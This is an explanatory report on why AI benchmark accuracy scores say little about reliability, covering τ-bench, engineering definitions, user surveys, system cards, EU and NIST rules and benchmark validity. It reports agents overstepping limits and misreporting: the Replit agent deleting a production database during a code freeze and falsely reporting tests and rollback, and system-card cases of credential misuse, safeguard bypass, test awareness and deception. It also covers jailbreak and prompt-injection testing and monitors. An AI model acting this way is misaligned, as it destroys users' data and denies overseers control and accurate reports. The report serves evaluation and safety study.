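# Benchmark scores and the reliability that AI users need: what is measured and what is missing

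## What does it mean for an AI system to be reliable?

Reliability is a product's ability to do what its users require for a stated time under stated conditions. Engineers have measured it for decades in aircraft, nuclear plants and telephone switching software. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly report the percentage of a set of test tasks that a system gets right. Buyers can compare products by that percentage, but they can't tell from it whether a task that went well today will go well tomorrow, or how much damage a failure will do.

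### One task, from request to score

Many AI products used at work are built on language models, which are networks trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) that simulates customer service at a shop and an airline. The name is pronounced "tau-bench" and stands for tool, agent and user.

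In one airline task, a customer named Mia Li wants to change her most recent reservation to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. If the airline can't change it, she wants to cancel and rebook. A language model plays Mia Li, following a written instruction that the agent under test never sees. The agent has the airline's policy, which forbids changes to basic economy tickets and allows cancellation only within 24 hours of booking. The agent looks up the reservation and finds a basic economy ticket booked 21 hours earlier, so it has to refuse the change and offer a cancellation and a new booking instead. Once the customer agrees, the agent calls a tool that writes the cancellation into the airline's database.

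The model in this scene is only the trained network. It produces only text, either messages to the customer or requests to use a tool. The software around it, called the scaffold, gives it the policy and the conversation so far, carries out the tool requests and returns the results. An agent is a system that takes a series of actions in this way to complete a task. "System" is a broader term that covers the model, its instructions, tools and software, and the hardware it runs on.

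A benchmark score measures the whole system, including the scaffold around the model, and the scaffold can distort the score. In December 2025, the maintainers of a Princeton leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, removed one agent's results because its scaffold contained examples from the test.

When the simulated customer ends the conversation, a script compares the database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. Yao and colleagues ran trials and reworded each customer's instruction until only one final state could be right under the policy. If the customer needed a piece of information, such as the size of a refund, the script also searches the agent's messages for it. The result is 1 or 0. The script does not otherwise grade how the agent words its replies or what it looks up, so scoring is fast and fairly objective.

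Yao and colleagues themselves point out that this scoring method can also overlook policy violations. An agent that processes a return without first asking the customer to confirm has broken the policy, but it can still score 1 if the final database is correct.

The airline part of τ-bench has 50 tasks and the retail part 115. An agent that passes 45 of the 50 airline tasks scores 90%. If the testers run each task several times, they average the success rates of all the tasks. The result, pass@1, is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and it is the usual headline figure. This average doesn't show which tasks failed, whether the same ones fail on every run, or what state the agent left the database in. It also ignores how serious a failure is, since charging for one suitcase too many and cancelling the wrong passenger's flight both count as 0.

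The successor, τ²-bench, adds a telecom setting in which the customer can also use tools, as in a technical support call. *MUA-RL* (2025), a paper on training agents for this kind of work, describes both versions. The telecom setting is more realistic, but the averaging still loses the same detail.

### The engineering definition

Electropedia's *reliability* (2015), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines reliability as the "ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given interval, under given conditions". Electropedia's *reliability* (2014) is nearly the same, but has "required function" instead of "as required".

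Under this definition, anyone who claims that a product is reliable must specify what it has to do, the conditions, including how heavily people use it and how they maintain it, and the interval, in a suitable unit such as hours, operating cycles or distance travelled. Electropedia's companion entry for *reliability* as a measure defines it as the probability, R(t₁, t₂), that the item performs as required from time t₁ to time t₂. The claim "This pump is 99% reliable" is therefore incomplete unless it also states what the pump is doing and for how long. A benchmark percentage can count as a reliability figure only for an interval of one attempt, under the conditions that the benchmark's designers chose.

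Software can be given a probability of failure even though it doesn't wear out. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, explained that any program of useful size accepts far more combinations of inputs than anyone could test, and that the inputs it receives in use are, for practical purposes, random. Failures therefore also occur at random, at some average rate. Musa and Ackerman defined a failure as any run whose output departs from the requirements, including a correct answer that comes too late, and sorted failures into classes by severity.

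If neither the software nor its use changes, the failure rate λ is constant and the probability of running for a time t without failure is

R(t) = e^(−λt).

If a system has a constant failure rate (λ) of 0.1 failures per hour, it has about a 90% chance of running for one hour without failure and about a 2% chance of running for forty hours without failure. Whether AI agents fail at a constant rate is an empirical question, but the example shows that a reliability figure of 90% means little unless the time period is stated.

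The same article defined the operational profile as the inputs a program meets in use, together with how often each occurs. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) later set out a systematic way to draw one up. A teaching example in slides by Musa (1999) lists the operations of a telephone service with their probabilities. Answered voice calls to subscribers without a pager make up 0.18 of the traffic, unanswered ones make up 0.17, fax calls make up 0.15, and other operations make up the rest. Testers then draw their test cases in those proportions. Musa and Ackerman argued that if testers do so strictly at random, the failure rate at the end of testing should match the rate customers later see.

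The profile of requests can change a score substantially even when the system stays the same. Suppose an agent handles 99% of simple bookings correctly and 60% of cases that depend on fare rules. It succeeds about 95% of the time at an airline where nine requests in ten are simple, but just under 80% of the time at one where only half are. τ-bench contains tasks that were chosen, with good reason, to be varied and difficult, but no airline's customers make requests in those proportions.

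### Two systems that score 90%

Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time. Reliability is how dependably it does what is required, under stated conditions and over a stated period or amount of use. A system can easily be capable of a task without being reliable at it.

Suppose an airline tests two agents on the same 50 tasks, many times over, and both score 90%. Agent A always fails the same five tasks, all of which involve splitting a payment between a voucher and a card, and always completes the other 45. Agent B can do all 50, but has a one in ten chance of failing on each attempt.

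B is more capable, since it can do every task in the test. The airline would probably still prefer A, because it can send voucher payments to its staff and let A handle the rest unsupervised. No part of the work is safe to leave to B, so the airline must either have a person check everything or accept errors without knowing where they are. A traveller who makes the same ordinary request ten times gets ten correct results from A, but has about a 35% chance of getting them from B.

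A's advantage depends on someone knowing where A fails, and on the operational profile. A would be a poor choice if half the airline's customers paid with vouchers.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) objects to accuracy scores on these grounds, because accuracy can't separate an agent that fails predictably from one that fails at random at the same rate. It argues that an agent like B may be useful as an assistant, because a person reviews its output before anything happens, but unacceptable working alone. *New Paper*, a plain-language post about the work by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, compares reliability in an agent with what people expect of a reliable coworker, who is right most of the time but also gives the same answer twice, copes when conditions are poor, admits to being unsure and makes mistakes that others can fix. The research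 turns those expectations into four dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

### The Replit incident

A case from July 2025 concerns the last of those expectations, that others can fix a system's mistakes. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an application with an agent from Replit. The agent writes and runs code from requests in ordinary language, which is known as vibe coding. The work went well at first. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), Lemkin had a prototype within hours and was soon paying hundreds of dollars beyond his subscription. By 18 July he was complaining that the agent hid bugs with invented data and falsely reported test results.

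Then the agent deleted the production database, which held the business's live records. SaaStr put the loss at 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which barred any changes without his permission, and by SaaStr's count had repeated his instructions eleven times in capital letters. When he asked about recovery, the agent replied that a rollback to an earlier version was impossible, but Lemkin tried one anyway and got the data back.

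Most of this account comes from Lemkin and his company, though Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable" (Fortune, 2025). The agent's explanation, that it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty, deserves less weight because a language model will produce an explanation on request whether or not it matches what happened, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback.

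The causes that people could check were more mundane. Replit kept development and live data in one database, so an agent experimenting during development could destroy live data. Masad also said, according to TechTarget, that the agent lacked access to the right internal documentation. Replit responded by moving development and live data into separate databases, improving rollback and promising a mode in which the agent could plan without touching code. These changes alter the system around the model. With separate databases, the same mistake by the same model would do much less harm, which is one reason to assess systems rather than models. SaaStr doubted, though, that the changes would enforce a code freeze.

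Suppose Lemkin had scored every request he made over those nine days. His success rate might have looked excellent, because the deletion would have been one failure among perhaps hundreds of results, with the same weight as a misaligned button. The rate would not have reflected that the system ignored an instruction, or that its false report nearly made a recoverable loss permanent.

### What users worry about

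Many AI users worry about unreliability. The largest body of evidence is *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Over one week in December 2025, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 people in 159 countries, and Claude then sorted their answers into categories. Unreliability, which included invented facts, false citations and the work of checking everything, was the most common concern at 26.7%, ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3%) and loss of human autonomy (21.9%).

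The same study has a higher figure, 37%, for people who described unreliability as getting in the way of good decisions at any point in the interview. By the same count, 22% described AI as helping them decide. Of those who raised the harm, 79% had experienced it first-hand. Nearly half of the lawyers had experienced it first-hand.

The respondents were all active Claude users, so people who had tried AI and given up on it are largely missing. Each respondent could name several worries, and the average was 2.3. Many who mentioned unreliability also mentioned something else, and concern about jobs predicted how someone felt about AI overall better than concern about unreliability did.

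*Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studied complaints that people posted unprompted on the discussion site Reddit. It used 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots, dating from November 2022 to June 2025. A language model sorted the reported problems into seven categories drawn up by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and its sorting agreed with human judgment on 87% of a hand-labelled sample. The largest category, "Valid and Reliable", which covers factual errors and inconsistent performance, averaged 61.3% of the reports across the chatbots. The next largest, on accountability and transparency, averaged 16.1%.

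Reddit's users aren't a representative sample, and 31 of the 51 forums were devoted to AI. The share of complaints about failures also doesn't show how often chatbots fail, since a chatbot that rarely fails could still draw most of its complaints for failing. And the complaints were about chatbots, most of them since replaced, rather than agents with access to a database. Still, the interviewees and the people posting on Reddit were quite different groups, and both put the same kind of problem first.

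Someone deciding whether to give a job to an AI system needs to know five things. Will it get this right every time, or only usually? Will it still work on long tasks, where an early mistake can spoil what comes after? Will it work for me, given how I ask and how well I can spot mistakes? How bad will its failures be, and can I undo them? Will what I learn about it today still be true next month?

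## What do vendors, regulators and buyers measure now?

A buyer looking for answers to those five questions usually starts with the launch page and system card that the developer publishes on release day. The launch page introduces the model with its best benchmark scores, while the much longer system card covers test results, limitations and safety evaluations.

### What developers publish

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems; 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test; and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Scores this close to the maximum can hardly distinguish between leading models. These tests also measure capability on tasks that few customers will ever give a model.

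In November, OpenAI put more weight on cost. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promised better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, the units of text that a model produces. Developers also advertise a context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once, but this doesn't measure how well the model uses a document of that length.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model sold with two levels of safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that prevent it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so a biology laboratory that buys Fable gets a different system from a laboratory with access to Mythos. Much of Anthropic's assessment also compares new models with earlier ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes the tests as "pre-deployment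 evaluations" and reports that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5 and has no new worrying tendencies.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports much that a headline score leaves out, including how the model performs under repeated attacks. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model to give harmful help that it has learned to refuse. In one jailbreak test, automated attackers converse with the model and change tactics in response to its answers, with a budget of n attempts. The model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, made a similar count for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to redirect an agent. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated rate of successful attacks was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt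 had the same independent chance of success, 8.5% over 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% per attempt, so a test with one attempt per scenario would have shown a rate about one-fourteenth as high.

In these tests, attackers make the repeated attempts. An airline could apply the same rule to ordinary work by checking whether an agent gets a refund right fifteen times out of fifteen.

Some of the jailbreak results also come with 95% confidence intervals, which show how much a figure might vary by chance if the testers drew another sample of similar prompts. The results on HealthBench, a public test of answers to health questions, don't have them. On the version for clinicians, Astra scored 68.2, or 64.7 after an adjustment for length. Longer answers have more chances to satisfy the grading criteria, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and Astra's answers averaged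 3,185. On 22 September, nearly three weeks after release, OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the original runs. A hospital comparing models in those weeks would have had the wrong scores. Confidence intervals wouldn't have revealed the error, because they only measure variation due to chance.

The card's best evidence about behaviour at work comes from a simulation of OpenAI's own engineering. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its internal use of Codex, its coding agent. It kept the earlier turns of each conversation unchanged and had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each generate a new final turn, while another language model simulated the tools. An automated monitor checked the results, including the models' written reasoning, and graded the severity of any misbehaviour from 0 to 4.

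Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Astra received 34 flags at this level and Sol received 73, but neither received any at severity 4. In one of Astra's cases, a user asked why notifications were arriving twice, and Astra took a secret key from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages. In another, the user asked for emergency changes to go live from an unreviewed branch of the code, and Astra edited the deployment script to bypass a safeguard that blocked this.

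Astra's 34 severe flags amount to about one in every 1,600 tasks. If the flags are independent chance events, the 95% interval for that count is roughly 24 to 48, well below Sol's 73, so the improvement is probably real for this mix of tasks. The monitor raised flags at severity 1 or 2 far more often, for problems such as overstating success. It did so in 13.6% of Astra's tasks and 19.5% of Sol's. How dependable Astra looks therefore depends heavily on which failures a customer cares about.

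OpenAI treats the simulation mainly as evidence about its own internal use, because outside customers do different work from its engineers. The earlier turns came from a mix of models, so the results can't include mistakes that Astra would have made at the start of a conversation and then had to work with. Astra's reasoning also showed that it was aware it might be in a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic.

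Other tests use real conversations but select difficult ones. To measure factual errors, OpenAI takes ChatGPT conversations in which users flagged a mistake, then checks whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. OpenAI warns that error rates on this set will be much higher than in normal use, and it gives a similar warning about its main safety benchmarks. In reliability engineering terms, these tests don't follow the operational profile. They can show that one model makes fewer errors than another on hard cases, but a customer can't use them to estimate how many errors to expect in a month.

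OpenAI also describes limitations in words. Astra sometimes uses privileged access without clear approval or gives automated jobs wider permissions than they need. The monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials. Astra's written reasoning is also less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour, which makes Astra harder to monitor. An IT department can use these statements to choose safeguards, such as keeping keys out of the agent's reach. It would still have to find out how often these problems occur in its own work.

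### How a release-time safety test works

A safety test puts a model in a situation in which it might misbehave and counts how often it does. One of OpenAI's tests uses Auto-review, a feature of Codex in which a second model checks certain commands and blocks unsafe ones. Each run begins just after Auto-review has blocked a command. The agent has an unfinished office task and a message telling it not to try anything substantially similar. It can stop or look for a safer way, but it fails if it retries much the same command or exploits a gap in how the testers configured the checker. Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, failed in 5% of runs, nearly always by retrying, while Astra never failed.

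In a closely related test, the barrier comes from the surrounding software, such as an error denying access to a file. Sol tried to get round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Astra had no failures in the other test, which measures much the same fault with a different barrier. OpenAI cautions that a test with no failures doesn't establish that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

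Instructions can change the result just as much. OpenAI tested agents in email, sales and project management software, using ambiguous requests and easily confused items, and counted outcomes such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data. Sol's rate was 18.8% without the written policy that tells agents when to ask for approval, and 8.0% with it. Astra's rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. The policy is on by default for users, so the figures with it describe what customers get.

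The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw a larger effect when it gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. It planned some of these carefully, for example by creating fake identities to get harmful code into a public software project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

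A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in about 41% of samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Because of this and the short testing time, Apollo didn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way.

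### The release that OpenAI called off

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the plan, and OpenAI confirmed this the same day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

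*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within authorised scope and the other on reporting the actions it had taken. Lemkin's agent at Replit had both faults.

The tests with blocked commands and access errors deal with scope. The GPT-6 Astra card also describes two tests of honest reporting. In one, the agent gets coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty, and the testers count misleading claims in its final message, such as claiming to have run a check that it didn't run. In the other, the task requires a broken search tool, and the testers count how often the final answer doesn't disclose this. Sol failed four times as often as Astra on the coding tasks and ten times as often with the broken tool. Both tests come much closer to what a user needs to know than a benchmark score does,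 because a user who gets a false report may not find out that anything went wrong.

OpenAI made the decision itself. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credited the company for it but argued that a private company shouldn't decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, on 17 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section titled "Blocker Deception". In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a detailed review of the card, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that OpenAI reported that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers and users intend, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI therefore released this model despite some decline in reporting, although poor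 reporting had helped to stop the previous release. The severity of the problem may have differed greatly between the two models. To judge how much reassurance a release decision offers, a buyer would need to know the pass mark as well as the result.

Sometimes a test leads to a repair instead. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and sent its first findings four days later. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early version rarely refused requests on a test about evading biological screening when OpenAI's separate filters were off. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault was in one layer of protection, not in the product customers would have used.

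OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* has since described a sequence of checks: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day of the shelving, made a more demanding proposal, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue advanced training runs. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about a product's risks. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict, which makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power difficult to match.

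### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sets binding duties, and those closest to reliability apply to high-risk systems, such as AI for hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also cover, among other things, the system's limitations and the foreseeable circumstances that could affect its performance.

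The Act doesn't set a numerical threshold for "appropriate". A provider could in principle declare an average over single attempts, the same kind of figure that appears on a launch page. The requirement to perform consistently goes further, but Article 15 doesn't specify how many times to repeat a task or how much variation is acceptable. Technical standards are supposed to specify these details.

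After the sale, Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its lifetime. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days of learning about them, but within 10 days if someone has died and within two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights. Most failures that annoy users are much less serious. A general coding agent like Replit's also isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so losing a customer's database wouldn't by itself require a report.

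Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 at the latest for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. Anyone relying on these protections may need to check which date applies to a particular system.

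Separate duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers must keep technical documentation and tell companies that build on their models about the models' capabilities and limitations. Developers of the most powerful models, which could pose "systemic risk", must also carry out evaluations, including adversarial tests, and report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties are binding. Its safety chapter focuses on large-scale dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. An assessment of those dangers would give little weight to everyday errors, such as misreading one invoice in fifty, even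 if they made the model useless to an accounts department.

### Guidance in the United States

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted a voluntary guide to benchmark testing, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2). It covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft concentrates on capability but notes that many of its practices also suit other properties, such as robustness.

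In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (31 March 2026), Princeton researchers asked for the guide to make reliability an objective alongside capability. They pointed out that NIST's own framework for managing AI risk already treats "Valid and Reliable" as the foundation of trustworthy AI, and that it takes its definition of reliability from an international standard whose wording nearly matches Electropedia's.

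That would change how testers run a benchmark. The draft lists the number of attempts per task as a setting, chosen mainly by weighing cost against uncertainty. The researchers would require repeated attempts, and used five per task in their own study. They would also have testers reword requests, introduce faults such as failed tool calls, and ask the agent how confident it is. Reports would include the worst outcomes and the spread of severity as well as the average. A developer claiming 90% accuracy would have to say whether the agent is meant to work alone or with a person reviewing it.

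The Princeton researchers were recommending their own framework, and they describe their evidence for it as preliminary and limited to a few benchmarks, though it covers 14 models and over 500 benchmark runs. The case for repeating a task doesn't depend on that framework, because a single run isn't enough to distinguish the airline's agents A and B. The draft already partly addresses this by encouraging testers to consider publishing results for individual tasks and to release transcripts of what the system did.

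The comment also contrasts AI 800-2 with aviation, where an aircraft system must meet a reliability target before it enters service, and the target depends on how serious the consequences of a failure would be. AI 800-2 is a guide to measurement and doesn't set a level that a product must reach.

Measurement is more advanced for medical devices. US law already requires manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. In September 2025 the Food and Drug Administration asked for public comment on how to measure the real-world performance of AI-enabled devices. The agency asked what measures hospitals and manufacturers use, where the data comes from and how they detect a decline in performance. The request created no new duties, but it concerns whether a device still performs as well as it did when the agency authorised it.

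### How organisations check the agents they use

Organisations that deploy agents have their own customers and data, so they can measure things that a developer can't. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025) reports a survey of 306 practitioners and 20 case studies based on interviews with teams, covering 26 fields. Human evaluation was the main method for 74%, and 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person had to step in. Respondents named reliability as their biggest development challenge, largely because it was hard to ensure, or even check, that an agent's work was correct.

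These figures help to explain how companies use agents that they don't fully trust. If a person checks the work every few steps, an error has less time to spread. The company can then start without a precise failure rate, though it needs staff time for the reviews. The system's reliability also depends on the reviewer's attention, which a benchmark run without a reviewer can't measure. The survey is biased towards people who build agents and were willing to discuss them, so it can't show how a typical buyer decides.

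A newer survey suggests that more companies record what their agents do than test them. LangChain, which sells software for building and monitoring agents, collected 1,340 responses in late 2025 for its *State of Agent Engineering*. About 89% of respondents had tools for tracing what their agents did, but only 52% ran tests on a fixed set of cases. About a third named quality as an obstacle to putting agents to work, more than named any other. LangChain's audience probably uses such tools more than most companies do, so the shares among all companies may be lower. Recordings are useful after a failure, but a company can't use them to estimate how often failures happen unless somebody reviews a sample and counts.

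Some large customers test a model before it goes on sale. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that customers with early access had run their own tests, and it published their feedback on the launch page. Such tests may fit a customer's work much better than a public benchmark. But a launch page is an advertisement, and a company has little reason to publish feedback from disappointed customers.

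### Why accuracy comes first

Developers and regulators have practical reasons to prefer benchmarks and release-time tests. The first is that a developer has to decide on a release before it has any customer data, and a fixed set of tasks gives results within days. SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra, including the repaired version, took less than three weeks and ended four days before the release. Monitoring in use would have revealed more about how the product behaves, but only after people were exposed to it.

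Fixed tests are also easy to repeat. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra, which is not the model that OpenAI shelved, and has sections on the same jailbreak, health, factual error and scope tests as the GPT-6 Astra card. Repeating tests makes models easier to compare, and the NIST draft lists comparability and cost control among its design principles. However, OpenAI warns that scores in older cards are generally not comparable with its latest results, because policies, graders and test data change.

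Cost mostly discourages repeated runs. Running every task five times costs about five times as much as running it once, and the average may hardly change, so a team under pressure to publish a score gains little from the extra runs. Measuring severity is also expensive, because someone has to decide which failures are serious and then read what the agent did, or trust another model to read it. The severity of a failure also varies between customers. An incorrect refund is a nuisance to an airline and could ruin a small shop, even though both would use the same test for whether the refund was correct.

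| Who measures | What | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, on launch pages | Benchmark accuracy, cost, context window | At release | Company's choice |
| Developers, in system cards | Safety tests, limitations, some repeated attacks and severity grades | Mostly before release, with later corrections | Content largely the company's choice |
| Outside testers such as SecureBio, Apollo and AISI | Dangerous capabilities, deception, acting outside scope | Days or weeks before release | Tests with access from the developer |
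| Providers of high-risk systems under the EU AI Act | Accuracy, robustness, performance in use, serious incidents | Before sale and throughout use | Binding; original start August 2026, postponement to December 2027 or August 2028 proposed |
| Developers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act | Documentation; for the most powerful, evaluations and serious incidents | Before and after release | Binding since August 2025; the code of practice is voluntary |
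| Testers who follow NIST AI 800-2 | Mainly capability on automated benchmarks | Whenever they run a benchmark | Voluntary, in draft |
| Makers of medical devices in the US | Deaths and serious injuries; possible measures of performance in use | After sale | Incident reports binding; the 2025 request for comment is not |
| Organisations that deploy agents | Human review, records of agents' actions, their own test cases | Before and during use | Own choice |

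## Does a benchmark score measure what it claims to measure?

A benchmark score counts successes on particular tasks, but developers and buyers usually want to draw a broader conclusion from it, such as that a model reasons well or can do a software engineer's work. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it claims to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as extroversion. In *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues compare AI benchmarks to LinkedIn's puzzle games, which rate players who finish quickly as "smarter than 95% of CEOs". The game may time everyone correctly and still be a poor test of intelligence.

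### From a quality to a claim

Benchmark designers define a quality they want to measure, choose tasks that should require it and write a scoring rule. Someone then makes a claim based on the score. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems. The quality is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the tasks are word problems with short answers, and the rule gives a point only if the answer matches exactly.

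Benchmarks often go wrong first in defining what they measure, because a familiar word like "coding" can cover several abilities. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and also calculates versions for single subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a software engineering score of 167 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 164 for GPT-6 Astra. But MindStudio, a company that sells software for building agents, reports 57.9% for Astra and 55.8% for Fable on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests long, messy jobs on a computer's command line. The differences are small, but a buyer who asks which model is better at coding could get either answer.

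A benchmark's tasks can fail to fully cover the quality it claims to measure, or they can also require an unrelated skill. Students take the American mathematics exam AIME without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on AIME problems therefore doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers, which are harder for language models. A logic puzzle can also require a complicated answer format, in which case a model that solves the puzzle but gets the format wrong will look worse at logic than it is.

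A scoring rule can also miss part of what matters. τ-bench's rule, for example, doesn't catch an agent that processes a return without asking the customer to confirm. Even a sound test can't support every claim. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) gives the example of a model that does well on multiple-choice questions from medical exams. The score may be good evidence of medical knowledge, but it doesn't show that the model has a doctor's expertise, because passing exams is a small part of a doctor's job.

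### The review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues studied how common these faults are. They searched 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and found 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to screen out papers that didn't fit, which left 522. Twenty-nine experts read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The experts answered 21 questions about each paper, covering the definition, the tasks, the scoring and the claims.

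Of the papers, 78.2% defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as is common for qualities like "harmlessness". So only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept.

Benchmark designers often chose tasks for convenience. They relied entirely on readily available data in 12.3% of the benchmarks and partly in another 27.0%. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure.

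Only 16.0% of the reviewed benchmarks used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results. These checks matter a great deal for small benchmarks. If an agent passes 45 of 50 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar tasks runs from about 79% to 96%. Another agent that passed 42 could easily be just as good. The interval only applies to tasks like the ones in the sample, so it doesn't correct for a poor choice of tasks.

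Some of these percentages would change with different reviewers. Two experts separately reviewed 46 randomly chosen papers from the set, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without publishing at a conference, and it stops at 2024, so it doesn't cover many of the tests on today's launch pages. It is still good evidence about the habits of academic researchers, who design many of the tests that companies later adopt.

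Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and apply them to GSM8K, which they consider a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics.

| Recommendation | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|
| Define the quality | The definition is clear, but the problems need both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and the score doesn't separate them |
| Measure only that quality | The problems also need arithmetic. The designers gave their own model a calculator but didn't build one into the benchmark |
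| Choose representative tasks | The problems are varied, but there are no reworded versions to test whether phrasing matters |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | The problems were all new |
| Prepare for leaked answers | There is no secret set of extra problems, and models do significantly worse on new problems of the same kind |
| Use statistics to compare models | The sample is large, and the paper gives the spread over several runs |
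| Analyse the errors | The paper has no error analysis |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | The paper explains how GSM8K improves on earlier problem sets, but not how far its problems test logical reasoning in general |

Error analysis is particularly useful for assessing reliability. Bean and colleagues mention one benchmark whose designers repeated their trials and found that the highest scores came from answers the models were unlikely to give. The models could do the tasks but would usually fail them.

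### Wrong answer keys and leaked answers

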